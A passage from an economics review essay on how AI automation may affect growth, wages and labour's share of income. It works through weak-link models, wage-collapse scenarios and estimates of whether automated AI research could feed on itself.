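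Aghion and colleagues find that the link between automation and capital's share of income weakens as they look more closely at automation itself. Carmakers bought 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, and the next largest buyer, computers and electronics, bought less than 12%. In transport equipment, capital's share has risen strongly over recent decades in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but it has fallen since 1995 in Italy and the United Kingdom, where firms could buy the same robots. By 2014 it was above 50% in the United States and around 20% in the United Kingdom. Across US industries, the growth in robots between 2004 and 2014 bore little relation to the change in capital's share. Aghion and colleagues list other possible influences, including the rise of very profitable dominant firms, higher markups and weaker unions, and conclude that nobody can yet infer the effect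 of automation from these shares.

Computers' share of income is a sharper test of whether σ is below 1, because the price of computing fell much faster than any other price. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers' share of private business output rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms bought far more computing power but spent a smaller share of their income on it, as they would if σ were below 1.

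### Jones's restatement for AI

Charles Jones applied the argument to current AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, despite the long record of steady growth in the United States. But he expects weak links to slow the acceleration until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying its benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could already help someone hack the financial system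 or a virology laboratory.

The term "O-ring" in economics goes back to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay in which an illustrative calculation finds that GDP would rise by only 19% even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which the calculation puts at half of the economy's inputs.

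Jones and Tonetti derive the formula behind such numbers. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a fraction S of spending, and machines become infinitely productive at all of them. Those tasks stop limiting output, and the others go on as before. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1−S))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
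| A third of spending | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of spending | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

The 19% gain reported from the essay fits a case where cognitive labour is half of all inputs and σ is 0.2. It also fits one where cognitive labour is a third of inputs and σ is 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti. Two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for work done at a computer. If cognitive labour is half of all inputs and σ is 0.3, the gain is 35%.

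These are one-off gains. To trace growth over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of the past 70 years, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. The 13% figure was 19% in an earlier draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change again.

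Conversable Economist concludes that AI will have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. Jones, in slides for the essay, puts more emphasis on the eventual size of the change. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and says a change that takes 30 years instead of five can still be very large in the end.

### Objections to the weak-link argument

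The results in the table depend on σ, and estimates of it vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean of 0.3, one recent paper with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and another with 0.5 to 0.7. Perfecting a third of the economy's tasks raises output by 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 158% if it is 0.7. These studies measure substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti regard as an upper limit on substitution between tasks. When capital gets cheaper, firms also automate more tasks, so capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. This is a reasonable argument that σ has been low in the past, but it doesn't show that σ will stay low.

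Coey objects that σ itself changes. When one industry becomes far more productive than another, people have a strong incentive to find ways of using its products in place of the other's. String quartets never got faster, for example, but recordings gave most listeners a good substitute for hearing them live, and Baumol acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had done this. The computer figures are evidence against expecting such substitution everywhere. Firms have had 25 years of very cheap computing and every reason to find new uses for it, but computers' share of income has still fallen. Cheap AI may be easier to substitute for other inputs than cheap arithmetic was, but nobody has measured this.

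Coey also argues that slow GDP growth could hide an enormous improvement in living standards, because a product that becomes almost free almost disappears from the statistics. This objection is weaker than it seems because, by his own account, accumulated GDP growth does track how well off people are if they divide their spending between goods in the same way at every level of income. In his economy of houses and code, people end up at most twice as well off, however much code they have.

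A more serious problem is that the one-off calculations hold everything outside the perfected tasks fixed. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI takes over all cognitive work and the people who used to do it produce nothing. If they all moved to the tasks the other half of the workforce does, the labour there would double. With the same number of machines and σ at 0.3, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%, and by more once savers used the extra income to build machines. The 48% is an upper limit for that number of machines, since an accountant cannot become an electrician overnight. But moving workers to the remaining tasks is how automation raises output in the 2019 model, so a calculation that leaves it out understates the long-run gain.

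Firms can also reorganise production so that they no longer need the difficult task. If redesigning a product or a building removes the need for a step, the weak link disappears without anyone automating it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can adopt better ways of doing a task, as farmers did when they moved from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor. But the list of tasks is fixed, so a firm can never drop one. New products can also bring new weak links, and Jones and Tonetti note that adding a task can reduce output where tasks are complements. They tried a version of the model with new kinds of goods and report that many of its predictions were the same.

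Which tasks are the bottleneck depends on how a model groups them. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) divides the economy into physical action, which includes manual labour, machines and computing hardware, and the instructions that direct it, which include human thought and AI. Production needs both. On this view, when AI makes thinking abundant, physical inputs, including computers, become scarce, and the limit on growth is how fast people can build them. Physical limits are also an objection to explosive growth.

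The long-run result also depends on whether people keep some tasks permanently. In the balanced-growth case of Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually take over every task, but people still do some at any given date. Jones and Tonetti compare this with two alternatives. If machines can never do 5% of tasks, such as caring for patients with dementia or teaching kindergarten, then with σ at 0.3, perfecting the other 95% multiplies output by 3.6. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task by some date, no task holds output back, capital's share goes to 100% and growth explodes.

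For the next few decades, the speed of automation matters more than its end point. When machines improve at their historical pace, the growth paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years. When they improve as fast as computers have, the paths separate well before 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% by then in the fastest case Jones presented. Past growth cannot settle the disagreement, because machines in most industries improved much more slowly than computers over the past 70 years.

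## What the models say about wages and labour's share

Automation can lower labour's share of income and raise wages at the same time, because

wage = labour's share × output per worker

In most of the models, automation by itself lowers labour's share, but wages can still rise. For example, if labour's share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises from 100 to 130, the wage rises from 60 to 65. The models' wage predictions differ because the models differ in how much output rises and in what work is left for people.

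### Displacement and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, separate the ways automation changes the demand for labour. The displacement effect pushes wages down as machines take over workers' tasks. The productivity effect works in the other direction, because automation cuts firms' costs and so increases output, which raises the demand for labour in the tasks people still do. That demand rises further when savers respond by building more machines, and when inventors improve the machines in tasks already automated, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the deepening of automation. New tasks for people are a stronger counterweight, because they tend to raise labour's share as well as wages.

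The balance between displacement and productivity depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, and machines do 40. If firms automate one more task, labour's share falls from 60% to 59%. If output did not change, the wage would fall by 1.7%. The table gives the results for three machines, using illustrative numbers.

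| | Machine costs 90% as much as the worker | 50% as much | 10% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, same number of machines | +0.1% | +0.7% | +2.3% |
| Wage, same number of machines | −1.6% | −1.0% | +0.6% |
| Output, after savers build more machines | +1.9% | +2.9% | +5.7% |
| Wage, after savers build more machines | +0.2% | +1.2% | +4.0% |

The machine in the first column is worth adopting, but it saves firms so little that the wage falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "so-so" technology. While the number of machines stays the same, the wage rises only if the new machine costs less than about 18% as much as the worker, so a machine that saves firms a little is worse for workers than one that saves them a lot.

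The last two rows show the long run. Automating a task makes machines scarcer and raises their rental price, so people save more and build machines until the price returns to its original level. The gains from automation then go to wages, the only other income in the model, so the wage rises in all three columns. Nordhaus credits Herbert Simon with the general result that technical progress in a standard growth model cannot lower both the return on capital and the wage. But labour's share stays at 59%, and output per worker rises by more than the wage, as Acemoglu and Restrepo also conclude.

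Deepening, by contrast, displaces no workers. If the machines that do the 41 tasks all became 10% more productive, output and the wage would both rise by about 4%, and labour's share would not change.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think the economy may be slow to reach its long-run state because workers' skills don't match those that new technologies require. They also think firms may automate too much, at the expense of other technologies that would raise productivity more.

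### Nordhaus's exploding wages

In Nordhaus's simulation, machines improve but never take over a task. The workforce is constant, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Labour's share falls towards zero, but output grows so fast that wages rise ever faster, and they are growing 200% a year by year 80.

The production function that introduced σ earlier explains how this can happen. Its wage is

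wage = ½ × (Y/L)^(1/σ)

With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.8, so when output grows tenfold the wage grows 6.3-fold. In the earlier example, where capital grows 100-fold, the wage grows 9.5-fold even though labour's share falls.

This result depends on abundant capital, which the simulation provides because the economy saves a constant fraction of its explosively growing output. It also depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for workers. That holds for any finite σ, so each extra machine makes workers a little more productive. The effect weakens as σ rises. At a σ of 5, a tenfold rise in output raises the wage by only 58%. If machines and workers were perfect substitutes, output would be ½K + ½L and the wage would stay at ½ however many machines the economy had.

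### Models in which workers lose

Nordhaus's simulation has only one kind of worker, which he regards as a shortcoming. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, divide workers by age and skill. In their model, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. As young people's wages fall, they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation therefore starts work in an economy with fewer machines and less skill, which lowers its wages further. The process eventually stabilises, but each generation may be worse off than the one before.

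Workers lose in this model because the savings that pay for new machines and skills come from the same young people whom machines replace. Automation therefore leads savers to build fewer machines, whereas in the models in the table above it leads them to build more. Sachs and Kotlikoff also show that suitable generational policy could leave every generation better off. The model is highly stylised, with only two periods, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not how likely it is.

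In *Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), robots raise output but can still hurt workers. They draw investment away from the machines that complement workers, so people who cannot compete with robots also have fewer tools to work with. According to Nordhaus's summary, young workers and future generations are more likely to lose when the saving rate is low, buyers switch easily between highly automated goods and other goods, and traditional capital complements labour. In a related model, *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues find that workers who lose good jobs may be unable to buy what the machines produce. Under some conditions everyone is worse off in the long run, though carefully designed redistribution can prevent this.

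Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2019) consider machines that are perfect substitutes for workers. Workers can then lose permanently if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. As machines multiply, they compete with workers for the land, so landowners gain. Without a fixed input, savers could build enough other capital to restore the wage.

In the 2018 model of Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, robots are close substitutes for workers, unlike traditional machines. Wages fall at first and recover as capital accumulates, but the recovery can take generations.

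Several of these results depend on how easily AI can replace workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) finds that better AI raises wages if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital, is below a threshold, and lowers them if it is above. The threshold is well above standard estimates of σ, so Yango treats rising wages as the realistic case. But those estimates are for existing technologies, while the pessimistic models are about machines that would replace people much more completely.

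### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to wages as AI advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks humans can. Their model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over ever more complex ones. They suggest measuring a task's complexity by the amount of computation a machine needs to do it. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, tasks are complements and a machine does an automated task as well as a worker does.

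In Korinek and Suh's model, creating new tasks cannot protect workers from automation. They argue that new jobs only recombine basic mental operations that people already perform. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a desired output, writing a prompt, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines can do all the basic operations, they can also do any new job made from them.

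The economy of 100 workers from the previous section shows how wages behave, with σ at 0.5 and A at 1:

| Automated share of tasks | Wage with 200 machines | Wage with 400 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.86 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2.56 |
| 60% | 1.38 | 2.56 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 80% or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Early automation raises the wage because the economy has plenty of machines and few workers. Later, workers crowd into so few tasks that one more worker adds little. Labour is scarce, and earns more than a machine, only while

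K/L > β/(1−β)

With 200 machines, this condition fails when firms have automated two thirds of the tasks. From then on, some workers do tasks that machines could do, and a worker earns the same as a machine. The wage is back to 1, which is what a worker would produce without machines.

This threshold does not depend on σ, but how fast wages fall does. When Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.2 and give each worker ten machines, wages climb steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated. As that share rises from about 83% to 91%, wages fall by about 85%. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that the next stage of automation is safe for workers.

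Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If savers could build machines instantly, wages would keep rising until the last task was automated. The wage would then drop to A, whatever savers did.

Suppose instead that machines never reach the last task, because firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, as in the balanced-growth case of Aghion and colleagues. What happens to wages then depends on how θ compares with the rate at which capital grows once machines do nearly all the work. In Korinek and Suh's calibration this rate is 18% a year, and σ is 0.5:

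- If θ is at most 9%, which is 18% × (1−σ), the economy follows the balanced path described earlier, and wages grow as fast as output.
- If θ is between 9% and 18%, wages grow at (18% − θ)/σ, which is slower than output. With θ at 12%, for example, wages grow 12% a year and output 18%, so labour's share goes to zero. Korinek and Suh write that labour's share goes to one in this range, but that contradicts their own growth rates.
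- If θ is above 18%, automation outruns capital, and the wage falls to A and stays there.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that past automation ran at 1.7% a year, far below these limits. But the 18%, like the threshold for the horse equilibrium, depends on how productive machines would be with almost no workers.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year makes output grow about 2% a year, and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, while output growth reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of tasks remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around year 9, when savers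 have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

Adding an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, to the model makes the outlook worse for workers. If that input receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even when firms automate only 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and after about 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Letting machines do research improves the outlook, because research raises A, and with it the wage that workers fall back to.

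### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that every kind of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that total compute grows without limit. He counts controlling robots and other hardware as work that compute can do. Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely without more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. His examples include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. Firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

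A worker whose skill machines can replicate then earns the value of the compute that would replace them:

wage = output from one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replace a worker, and each unit produces 3 units of output, so the worker earns 30. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, labour receives half of all income. With 99,000 units of compute, labour receives 1%, but each worker still earns 30. Firms leave some supplementary work to humans, and the people who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

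Labour's share could become vanishingly small on Restrepo's figures. He puts the economy's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and cites estimates that it could eventually reach 10^54. He puts a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18, so several billion people together still have thousands of times more computing capacity than all existing computers. His result therefore describes a distant limit and is of little use for predicting the next decade.

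Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as they had before. The result holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, workers in the zone would have to compete with machines for it. The sum of wages and land income would still not fall, but that helps only the workers who own land.

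This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two comparisons start from different points. Restrepo's starts from an economy with no compute, like the row of the table with no automation, where the wage is 1. After full automation the wage is 1 again. Korinek and Suh describe the fall from the peak in between.

Whether such a fall happens depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, firms automate each task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout. Workers in some occupations may still lose income for a while as machines take over some of their tasks. If algorithms are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and wages can jump up or down. Workers who can still do something that machines cannot may earn a large premium, but they lose it once machines can do all of their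 tasks.

In Restrepo's model, wages can rise after that if AI does research, because better knowledge raises the output from each unit of compute. Labour's share still goes to zero, because the amount of compute grows too.

Wages also grow as labour's share vanishes in Nordhaus's simulation, but for a different reason. They grow without limit, which requires that machines can never fully reproduce what a worker does. Otherwise, under Restrepo's assumptions, firms would replace workers with compute once the wage exceeded the fixed cost of doing so, which would cap the wage. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, by contrast, machines can already do the young workers' jobs. The wage predictions depend on whether any task remains that machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply.

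## Automating the production of ideas

In the models so far, machines take over the work of making goods, but people still supply the new ideas that long-run growth depends on. Aghion and colleagues also ask what happens when firms automate research. They note that machines already do many research tasks, such as analysing data and sequencing genomes, so they use the same task model for research as for goods.

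### Research as a list of tasks

To keep the effect of research separate, they assume that people make goods without machines. Output is then A × L, and output per worker equals the stock of ideas, A. If machines do a share β of research tasks and R researchers do the rest,

new ideas per year = A^φ × [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1−β) × (R/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The part in square brackets is the production function of the weak-link model, with researchers in place of workers. Without automation, the bracketed part equals R, and the equation becomes Jones's R × A^φ, with λ = 1.

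If firms raise the automated share of research from 50% to 60% and then stop, the long-run effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

- *σ below 1.* Machines multiply until only people limit research. When σ is 0.5, each researcher then achieves as much as 1/(1−β)² researchers without machines, which is 4 at 50% automation and 6.25 at 60%. The change has the same effect as hiring 56% more researchers once. With φ at −2 and the number of researchers growing 1% a year, growth in ideas jumps from 0.33% to 0.52% a year, but half of the extra growth disappears within 50 years and the rest follows. The stock of ideas ends up 16% larger than it would have been. Only if φ were 1, as in Romer's model, would growth stay higher.
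- *σ equal to 1.* New ideas are proportional to A^φ × K^β × R^(1−β). Better ideas raise output, savers turn part of the extra output into research machines, and the machines help to produce more ideas. A higher β strengthens this feedback, so a single rise in automation increases growth permanently. If the population and the number of researchers both grow at a rate n, ideas grow at n/(1−φ−β).
- *σ above 1.* Research no longer requires researchers, and savers can keep ideas growing by building machines, even if nobody automates another task.

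The table shows long-run growth in ideas when n is 1%:

| | φ = −2, 50% automated | φ = −2, 60% automated | φ = 0, 50% automated | φ = 0, 60% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 1% | 1% |
| σ = 1 | 0.40% | 0.42% | 2% | 2.5% |
| σ above 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | rises without limit | rises without limit |

Aghion and colleagues focus on σ below 1, partly because a higher σ would produce explosive growth "under fairly general conditions" without any automation. But that argument holds only if φ is at least 0. If φ is −2, as Jones estimates for the United States, a σ above 1 produces growth of only 0.5% a year.

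### Continuous automation

Automation can raise long-run growth even with σ below 1 if it never stops. Call the researchers' multiplier C, which was 4 and then 6.25 in the example. Once machines are abundant, new ideas per year equal A^φ × C × R, and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = C × R / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

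growth of ideas = (g_C + growth of researchers) / (1−φ)

where g_C is the growth rate of C. It is the formula from Jones's model with g_C added. If inventors automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, g_C equals θ/(1−σ), just as it does for workers who make goods.

If σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1) and θ is 1%, C grows 2% a year. If the number of researchers also grows 1% a year and φ is −2, ideas grow (2% + 1%)/3, or 1% a year, compared with 0.33% without automation. With a constant number of researchers, ideas would still grow 0.67% a year, whereas without automation their growth would gradually fall to zero. This is one answer to Jones's worry that growth will slow when the population stops growing.

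The formula also requires the number of research machines to grow faster than C × R, which grows 3% a year in the example. In the model, capital grows only as fast as output, which here grows 2% a year, so machines would become the scarce input and growth in ideas would settle at 0.5% instead of 1%. Aghion and colleagues note that the condition holds if φ is above 0, but it fails at −2 with these numbers. To reach 1%, the economy needs research equipment that gets cheaper relative to other goods. Computers have done so for decades, but laboratories, telescopes and clinical trials have not become cheaper as quickly.

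### Searching among combinations

A low φ can have several causes. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that people need longer to reach a field's frontier as knowledge accumulates. Another is fishing out, meaning that researchers find the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues expect AI to help with the burden of knowledge, because a machine may be able to absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. But fishing out would limit machines as well as people, because both would be searching for the same ideas.

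Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, give these causes separate parameters. One measures how much existing knowledge a researcher can use, another covers fishing out and complexity, and a third measures how easily researchers form teams. In their model, new knowledge comes from combining existing knowledge. Ten ideas can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million, so the hard part is knowing which combinations to try. Agrawal and colleagues give genomics, drug discovery, materials science and particle physics as examples of fields with this problem. AI helps by predicting which combinations are most promising.

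Suppose one candidate molecule in 1,000 works and a laboratory tests ten a week. It finds a useful molecule about every two years. If a predictive model ranks the candidates and one in 50 of the top-ranked ones works, the laboratory finds one every five weeks. It has not automated any testing, and the gain shrinks as it works down the list. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* later modelled this process directly, as a sequence of costly tests in an order that a predictive model chooses.

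This model is an alternative to the task model because AI changes how productive the search is, rather than taking over a researcher's tasks one by one. Its conclusion about growth is also more modest. Aghion and colleagues summarise it as showing how AI can speed up growth along a transition path, until the economy returns to its long-run growth rate. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) traces the difference between economists' two leading views of AI in science to their assumptions about how knowledge is produced.

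The two models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. If prediction becomes nearly perfect while tests still take weeks, testing becomes a weak link, and further progress depends on whether machines can also do the tests.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

All these results depend on φ. The best-known evidence on it comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

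They found a steep fall almost everywhere they looked:

- *Computer chips.* The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
- *Crops.* For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell by about 5% a year.
- *The US economy.* Research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years.

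These falls imply different values of φ. An 18-fold rise in research effort over some 43 years is growth of about 7% a year, while a doubling of transistors per chip every two years is growth of about 35%. If λ is 1, dividing 7 by 35 gives 1−φ, so φ is about 0.8 for chips. For the whole economy it is about −2. A 1% increase in research effort therefore eventually raises transistors per chip by 5%, but productivity in the economy by only a third of a per cent. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but to such different degrees that an aggregate φ is a poor guide to any particular field.

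One objection concerns how the study measures progress. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, a falling percentage growth rate is normal and doesn't show that research has become less effective. But research effort has grown many times over while the yearly amounts have not, so research effectiveness still declines when progress is measured in amounts, though by less.

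The other objection is that the problem may lie in turning ideas into growth. Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of US firms over 46 years in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). Patents per researcher had risen, and the link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, likewise identifies implementation as the obstacle and notes that economies have already added a great many researchers. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several patents. But if the objection is right, automating research would produce more ideas than a φ of −2 suggests, and less growth from each.

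### Computing power and researchers in AI research

Automation has gone furthest in AI research, and economists have begun to estimate the same parameters for that field. The stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power ("compute") to reach a given level of performance. The main inputs are researchers and compute, which laboratories use to run experiments and AI systems that help with the research.

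Whether compute can replace researchers depends on σ. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) assumes that σ is 1 and infers the exponent on compute from payrolls. The exponent is about 0.20 in US research organisations, compared with 0.45 for capital in the whole economy. At 0.20, computing resources that double every two years should double research output about every ten years. AI papers and patents grew at that pace. Scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard performance tests, doubled every two and a half to three years, which Douglas and Verstyuk attribute partly to the growing share of computing that goes to AI. The match with papers and patents does not show that σ is 1, because the calculation assumes it.

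In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies adjusted their mix of staff and compute when relative prices changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as inconclusive. They range from firms having to use staff and compute in fixed proportions to being able to substitute one for the other easily, which covers all three cases in the first table above.

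Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Returns to software research

The other parameter is the return to research, λ/(1−φ), the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers did all the research. Doubling their efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With a return above 1, those researchers would more than double efficiency again, and progress would accelerate. With a return below 1, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. The return for chips is about 5, but better chips contribute little to research on chips,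 so this feedback does not occur.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

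Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. All of the estimates are far above the one-third that Jones's φ implies for the whole economy.

Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, thinks this single number leaves something out because the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Under that equation, enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. He therefore applies the task model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research, with compute in place of capital, and holds both compute and human staff fixed.

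In this version, AI progress can raise efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do, or capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks left to people hold research back. Capability alone is not enough either, because it spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding to the number of AI researchers. A self-sustaining acceleration requires two ratios to be above 1:

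efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = g_C / growth of research effort

Here g_C is again θ/(1−σ), where θ is the rate at which software progress shrinks the share of AI research that only people can do.

Tadepalli puts annual growth at 2.5-fold for efficiency and 2.4-fold for research staff, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability he uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share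 of AI research by about two thirds a year. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45, ranging from 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability figure depends on assuming that the 96 tasks in METR's tests resemble AI research and that the rarity of very long tasks follows a particular mathematical pattern. Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. The efficiency figure matters more because it was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them, but he warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. No combination produced an acceleration when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, while 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth.

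The result could fall below the threshold for two reasons. First, Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone, although compute for experiments has also grown quickly. If total research effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency returns would be 0.84. Second, past gains in efficiency may not continue without more compute. In one study he uses, researchers retrained old AI systems with and without particular innovations. Efficiency had improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from everything else. If new algorithms keep needing larger computers to be effective, a loop that runs on a fixed stock of compute would soon weaken.

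### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop more directly, by asking how much research people get out of better AI. They multiply three numbers:

- *The return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and so, by their estimate, does research effort, so the return is 1.
- *The effect of efficiency on capability.* They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points.
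- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research productivity, and it is the number they know least about.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so one more point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56, so they conclude that the loop does not sustain itself yet. A loop of this strength still speeds up progress, but only in proportion to the people and computers that companies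 add.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. On the other hand, the return to research is uncertain too. Apart from a figure of 1.5-fold for small training runs, the estimates of algorithmic progress that they list run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the threshold changes with them:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
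|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The technical workers METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Even a twofold gain comes to about 4% a point, which is too little in every row of the table. If the tenfold estimate were right, a gain of 9% a point would be enough.

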